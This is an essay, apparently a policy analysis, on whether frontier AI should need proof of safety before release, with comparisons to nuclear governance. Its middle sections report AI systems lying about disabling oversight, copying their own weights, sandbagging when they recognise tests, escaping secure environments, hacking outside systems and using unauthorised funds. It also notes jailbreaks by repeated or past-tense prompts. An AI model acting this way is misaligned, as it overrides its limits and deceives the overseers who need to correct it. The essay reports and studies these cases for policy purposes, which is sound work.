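When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, Anthropic could switch off its two best models for everyone because customers reached them through its servers. Nobody could switch off an open-weight model this way. AISI points out that once a developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model.

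This strengthens the case for checking before release. A regulator may be able to reverse a hasty approval of a closed model, but approval of an open-weight release is final. It would make sense to require stronger evidence for open-weight releases and to test those models without their safeguards, since users can remove them. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

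Strict rules for open models would also sacrifice some benefits. Hospitals and banks can run these models without sending private data to a supplier, and safety researchers can study them in ways that closed models do not allow. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says defences that stop one attack can fend off millions more. That argument supports publishing models that mainly help defenders more than it supports publishing every model. Defenders also have to install a fix on every system, because an attacker needs only one that lacks it.

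The same property weakens the protection one country's check can provide. An American law could bind Amazon, but not Moonshot publishing in China. A government can extend its reach by requiring proof of safety from anyone who sells in its market, as drug regulators do with foreign manufacturers. This works on companies that want the sales but does little about free downloads, and current American arrangements include no such requirement. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly covers some closed models and, so far, no open ones.

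### A rival one year behind

Suppose a developer in country A finishes a powerful new model, and A's regulator refuses to allow its release without proof of safety. Country B has no such rule. A developer there reaches the same level a year later and releases its model at once. Assume that each unchecked release has a 1% chance of a worldwide loss of control, and that a check never passes a dangerous model. The total chance of disaster then depends on whether the two models would fail for the same reason:

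| | Unrelated flaws | The same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country checks | 1.99% | 1% |
| Only A checks | 1% | 1%, a year later |
| Both check | 0% | 0% |

If the flaws are unrelated, A's rule removes about half the risk even though B ignores it. If both developers use similar methods and make the same mistake, A's rule only postpones the disaster by a year. Real cases probably fall in between, since developers read the same research. The delay helps most if researchers in A discover the flaw and tell B, which has a strong reason to listen because its own people are in danger.

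The rule gives less protection against misuse. If B's developer publishes the weights, criminals in A can have the model the same day, and A's rule has protected the public for one year. People could use that year to repair software and prepare for attacks. If A's developer needs three years to produce its proof, A gives up three years of benefits for one year of protection. After the first year, A's regulator would also face heavy pressure to allow the model, because it would be keeping it from honest customers while people abroad used an equally capable one. The rule would still reduce the risk of losing control of A's own model.

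A's rule could also change how long B takes. Followers can learn by studying a released model's answers, which they cannot do while the model awaits approval. They may not even know that its abilities are possible. Ord notes that the Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme as soon as Hiroshima proved such a weapon worked. But B might steal the model during the wait, and then A's rule would protect nobody from B. A premarket requirement therefore needs strict security for models awaiting approval.

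### Which lag favours which policy

A premarket requirement in one country works best when developers can produce the required evidence faster than rivals can catch up. A six-month review would have taken up little of the four-year American lead over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, but it would take up most or all of the current lag between closed and open-weight AI models. If that lag grew to two years, a regulator would have time for a serious review, and a developer that failed would have time to try again.

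State control would be most useful if the leading developer kept widening its lead. According to Rhodium Group, some American supporters of tight chip controls expect this to happen once AI systems can build their successors without human help. A government that took over the leading developer would then have technology that nobody else could get for years. If rivals were four months behind, it would gain a four-month lead and have to keep paying to maintain it.

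For nonproliferation, the most important figure is how quickly the cost of training falls. If training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches $1 million after:

years = ln(1,000) / ln(r)

If costs fall threefold each year, a billion-dollar AI project will cost a million dollars after 6.3 years, and if they fall tenfold, after 3 years. Governments could restrict a billion-dollar project to a few known companies, but thousands of organisations can afford a million dollars. The new American rules will also test whether governments can slow the spread by withholding chips. If strict enforcement doubles the gap in computing power and Chinese open-weight models fall 18 months behind, they can. If the lag stays at four to seven months, something other than chips is driving the spread.

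The faster AI capabilities spread and get cheaper, the stronger the critics' case for dropping the nuclear comparison. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a home graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If a dangerous capability reaches home computers that quickly, governments would do better to spend the year protecting likely targets than to rely on keeping the model scarce. Patel's laws against harmful uses would also apply wherever the model came from, provided the police could find its user.

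## How the size of the danger is established

The value of a premarket safety requirement depends on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Sceptics often say that supporters should verify the stakes before asking developers to prove anything. This could mean showing how much harm is possible, how likely it is, or whether a particular system could cause it. The amount of possible harm can be known without its likelihood, as when a general knows what a warhead would do to a city but not whether anyone will launch it.

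### What Trinity and Hiroshima settled

Before the Trinity test, even the bomb's designers disagreed about its power. Physicists at Los Alamos ran a betting pool on the yield, in which Oppenheimer guessed the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT and Teller guessed 45,000. The test ended the argument, and outsiders could check the answer. If a fireball in air of density ρ reaches radius R at time t, the energy of the explosion is roughly:

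E ≈ ρR⁵ / t²

Photographs show a radius of about 140 metres after 25 milliseconds. With air at 1.2 kg per cubic metre, that gives about 10^14 joules, or 25 kilotons of TNT. In 2021 Los Alamos scientists analysed debris from the test and got 24.8 kilotons. (The close match is partly luck, because the formula leaves out a constant near 1.)

The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the Trinity test and Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the deaths from the two bombings by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Despite this uncertainty, nobody could doubt that one bomb could destroy a city, or that another bomb of the same design would do it again.

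Nobody has observed the worst that nuclear weapons might do. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. In 2018 a Los Alamos group calculated that a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, would send much less soot into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies assumed. The belief that nuclear war could end civilisation therefore rests on models, as similar beliefs about AI do. Climate scientists can at least check parts of their models against volcanic eruptions and large forest fires.

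People also still disagree about how likely nuclear war is. President Kennedy put the odds during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought they might have been as high as 1 in 100. The 81 years since Nagasaki without a nuclear attack do not settle the question. If the risk had been the same every year, they would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 3.6%. At that rate, an attack within 20 years would be slightly more likely than not.

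Hiroshima showed how dangerous the bomb was, but that was not enough to bring it under control. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that governments will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several founders of the nuclear order thought they could not stop the spread, and governments took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority.

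Several works in the review by Hatz contrast the unified response to Hiroshima with today's disagreement about AI. Röhrlich's history suggests this contrast is overstated. In 1946 American and Soviet diplomats agreed that the bomb was terrible but could not agree on what each side should give up. A shared view of AI's dangers might make regulation easier within one country, but it would not by itself produce a treaty.

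### The evidence on AI in late 2026

The broadest assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce. It listed three conditions for losing control of an AI system: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The report concluded that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, although relevant ones were improving.

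Much of the evidence came from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated oversight system and then lied about it. In another experiment, a model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and they lost track of long tasks.

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and some of it is out of date. They reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their judgement that AI could not yet escape human control is therefore less reliable for the newest models than for those they studied.

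In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new AI models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These results do not show that a novice could succeed or how likely an attack is. Someone with good instructions still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to tell how much those obstacles still protect the public.

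In 2026, some behaviour that researchers had seen in laboratories began to affect other people's computers. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. SiliconANGLE reports that they had earlier edited pages on a wiki for about four weeks, and that some of those pages let them work out when their sessions were about to end. Backups appeared when a moderator began deleting the pages in June.

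OpenAI then began publishing cases in which its models took unauthorised actions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but carried on. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It first reasoned that it could use the wallet because the details were public, and later that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

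In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during training and evaluation, and apologises for its response. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that the company took months to disclose the breach. Compton's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Medicare statistics, but that the company found no evidence that it reached patient records.

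These cases are good evidence that models sometimes bypass access controls to finish a task, and that their developer may not notice for months. They are much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. The known damage was small, and the agents seem to have been trying to complete their assignments. To take control from its operators permanently, a system would also have to withstand their attempts to stop it, which is much harder than bypassing a website's access controls.

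Calculating a rate from the 19 cases would also require knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. The count is probably too low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that two researchers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

Both sides can explain the incidents. Someone who regards misbehaviour as an ordinary engineering fault would expect cases like these while companies are still learning to contain agents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks automated graders had probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating, which made further cheating more likely. A company can try to fix that fault, and OpenAI says it has improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Someone who expects a catastrophe would also predict small incidents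 first, and would worry about the same fault in a more capable system.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, as reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions accurately, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

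This is unusually credible evidence of a fault, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to find none. It also shows that a developer can set a standard that a frontier model fails. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation delayed it by weeks rather than decades.

But the two results only compare one model with another. Finding that a model deceives people more often than its predecessor does not show whether the predecessor was safe. The tests also measured misbehaviour on assigned tasks, and nobody has established how often a model must exceed its authority on such tasks before it becomes likely to do something irreversible.

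In an August interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman said OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The company had paused one training run for two weeks and put a larger one on hold. Outsiders can reasonably infer that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but the length of the pause doesn't tell them how likely a catastrophe is.

### How far experts disagree

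In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers on these questions. They contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15%. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

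The answers varied with the wording of the question. Respondents asked about future AI advances in general gave a median of 5%. A separate group, asked only about disasters from a failure to control AI, gave 10%, although the narrower danger cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Building AI systems also does not make someone good at forecasting, and the researchers who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the true probability is 5%, though it is decent evidence that many people in the field take the danger seriously.

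The 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite asked even less of its respondents, who worked on language processing. They only had to say whether it was *plausible* that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably have said yes.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 makes a direct comparison with nuclear risk possible. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. These were their median estimates for the years to 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

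| | Experts on that risk | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of two for nuclear weapons and nearly six for AI. Their estimates of the risk of extinction differed by a factor of seven or eight for both. Decades of nuclear evidence seem to have narrowed disagreement about the kind of war people can picture, but not about extinction, which nobody has seen.

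Some of the disagreement about AI may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and protection from shutdown. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This does not show that they were wrong, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

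A premarket requirement does not need everyone to agree on the size of the risk. A 5% risk is 5,000 times the illustrative limit for loss of control in *Affirmative safety*. Someone who thought the risk was a thousand times smaller would still put it at five times that limit. This calculation should fail to persuade only people who think the disaster is impossible, or so unlikely that no sensible rule should address it. However, the survey asked about AI as a whole, whereas a regulator might apply the limit to each model.

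### Who has to show what first

A regulator cannot demand a safety case from everyone who writes software, so it needs grounds for choosing whom to ask. Sceptics such as McGinnis want those grounds to include evidence that the danger is real. Advocates answer that the first conclusive evidence might be an AI catastrophe, after which nobody could use it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that do little good if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

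A rule that anyone could trigger by imagining a disaster could apply to anything. But if sceptics accept only an actual disaster as evidence of the danger, nobody can prove them wrong until it is too late to prevent one.

A danger can be demonstrated without killing anyone. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck urged the government to show the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. AI companies can similarly test whether a model can plan a cyberattack on a simulated network. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate safely, because a convincing demonstration would need a system capable of defeating its operators, and such a system might escape its containment. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a supposedly secure environment, and they were far from the most dangerous systems imaginable.

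Governments have sometimes acted without a demonstration of the danger. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in battle. They gave up little by doing so, because no large industry depended on such lasers. More commercial value is at stake with AI, which gives sceptics a better reason to ask for evidence.

Dividing the burden of proof is more promising than giving all of it to one side. The government would first have to show that a model meets some test of power or danger, and the developer would then have to show that it had reduced the risk. In his dissent in the French nuclear tests case, Weeramantry asked New Zealand for a similar first showing. The first showing must be much easier than proving that a catastrophe will happen, or the rule would never apply.

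### Triggers for a requirement

Training compute is the simplest trigger for safety requirements. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model carries "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate and reduce the risks but need not prove the model safe before release. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and people can agree on whether a training run exceeds the threshold even if they disagree completely about the risk of extinction.

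However, compute is a poor measure of danger. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5 with far less compute, so a threshold set between them would cover GPT-5 but miss Kimi K2.5. Developers also increasingly improve models after the initial training, or by letting them compute for longer when answering. Lowering the threshold to include efficient models would also include many harmless ones. European law reduces these errors by letting developers argue that their model is an exception and letting the Commission add models below the threshold.

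Tests of a model's abilities measure the danger more directly. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the American government restricted GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's best models in mid-2026 because of what they might be able to do. A restriction based on ability exempts a large model that cannot do anything dangerous. But it can apply only after the model has been trained and tested, and a thief could steal the model before then.

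How much harm a trigger's errors do depends on what a flag leads to. Suppose developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others would catch 8, miss 2 and flag 19 harmless ones. The 2 missed models would get through whatever a flag leads to. The 19 wrong flags are tolerable if they lead to three months of further testing, but if they lead to a demand for proof that nobody can supply, 19 useful products can't be sold.

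Regulators could also use past incidents as a trigger, for example by requiring a safety case from any developer whose agents had broken into an outside system. Few people would dispute that such a developer has something to explain, but the rule would punish those who look hardest for misbehaviour and publish what they find. A company with poor monitoring would avoid the requirement because it would have no incidents on record.

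### Why a clean test proves less than a failed one

If testers watch a model break into a realistic network, they know that it can. If they watch it fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have asked badly. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, and s the chance that the tests would reveal it. If the tests never raise a false alarm, then after a clean result the chance that the model has the ability anyway is:

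p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.4%. If they catch only 30%, a clean result lowers it to about 15%, so the regulator has learned very little.

There are several reasons to think s is often low. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests, and that some have scored lower after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Testers have limited time, while users may spend years finding better prompts and tools. In tests of weapons research, testers also have to use harmless substitutes for the real task. Researchers have also got past safeguards simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

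A test that finds a dangerous capability can also be misleading. A model that answers hard questions about viruses has shown knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs. A positive result is conclusive only about the task the testers set, and the less that task resembles a real attack, the less a regulator should infer from the result.

Researchers can measure s by hiding abilities in models on purpose. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered it. Regulators could use such models to check their own testers, although an ability that a model hid without being trained to might be harder to recover.

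Researchers have not even agreed on what to test when assessing the risk of loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) still lists ways of assessing that risk as a subject that needs research. Testers have to look for each dangerous ability separately, and may not have thought of the one that turns out to cause harm.

### How much agreement each policy needs

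The policies in this debate differ in who has to be convinced, and of what:

| Policy | Who must agree | What they must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against harmful uses | One legislature | The act is harmful, whoever or whatever commits it |
| Testing and reporting above a trigger | One legislature | Severe harm is possible |
| Premarket safety requirement | One legislature and its regulator | Severe harm is likely enough to justify delay, and some evidence could show that a system is safe enough |
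| State control | One government | Private ownership of AI threatens the state or the public |
| Chip controls | The main supplier countries | AI would be dangerous in certain hands |
| Global moratorium | Every country able to build frontier AI | Going ahead is worse for that country than stopping |

State control can require little agreement about safety. A government that wants a powerful technology for itself may take it over even if it doesn't believe the technology could malfunction. In 1946 Congress could see that the bomb worked, and it made nuclear weapons a state monopoly without having to estimate the chance of an accident.

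A premarket requirement is harder to agree on, because legislators must accept a claim about likelihood as well as possible harm. They can avoid part of the argument by starting with tests that everyone accepts and tightening the standard as evidence accumulates. But the evidence could accumulate too slowly, which is the advocates' original complaint.

A moratorium needs the most agreement among governments, because each must believe that the danger outweighs the benefits to itself and trust that inspectors would catch a rival who cheated. Hiroshima did not produce that much agreement about nuclear weapons.

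### Findings that would narrow the dispute

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about two months. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups then considered which discoveries before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best candidates was an independent finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but it would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups.

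The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The worried group put the probability of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become dangerous and how well people would respond in the meantime. Recent progress is evidence about the timing, and sceptics who expected powerful agents to take many decades should have changed their estimates by now.

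For biological weapons, a controlled trial would help more than another quiz. Researchers could ask novices to carry out harmless laboratory procedures similar to the dangerous ones, and give a randomly chosen half of them access to an AI model. If the group with the model did no better in several large trials, people should worry less about novices. If that group did much better, companies would have to explain why their safeguards were sufficient.

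For loss of control, the most useful evidence may be whether AI agents keep exceeding their authority after developers fix the controls that failed. OpenAI could publish how many tasks its agents attempt each month, how many times they exceed their authority, and how severe each case is. Outside testers could plant some violations to measure how many the monitors miss. If the violation rate kept falling as models became more capable, the incidents of 2026 would look like the early faults of a new technology. But if each generation found new ways around controls that had stopped the last one, it would be much harder to argue that regulators should wait for a clearer warning.
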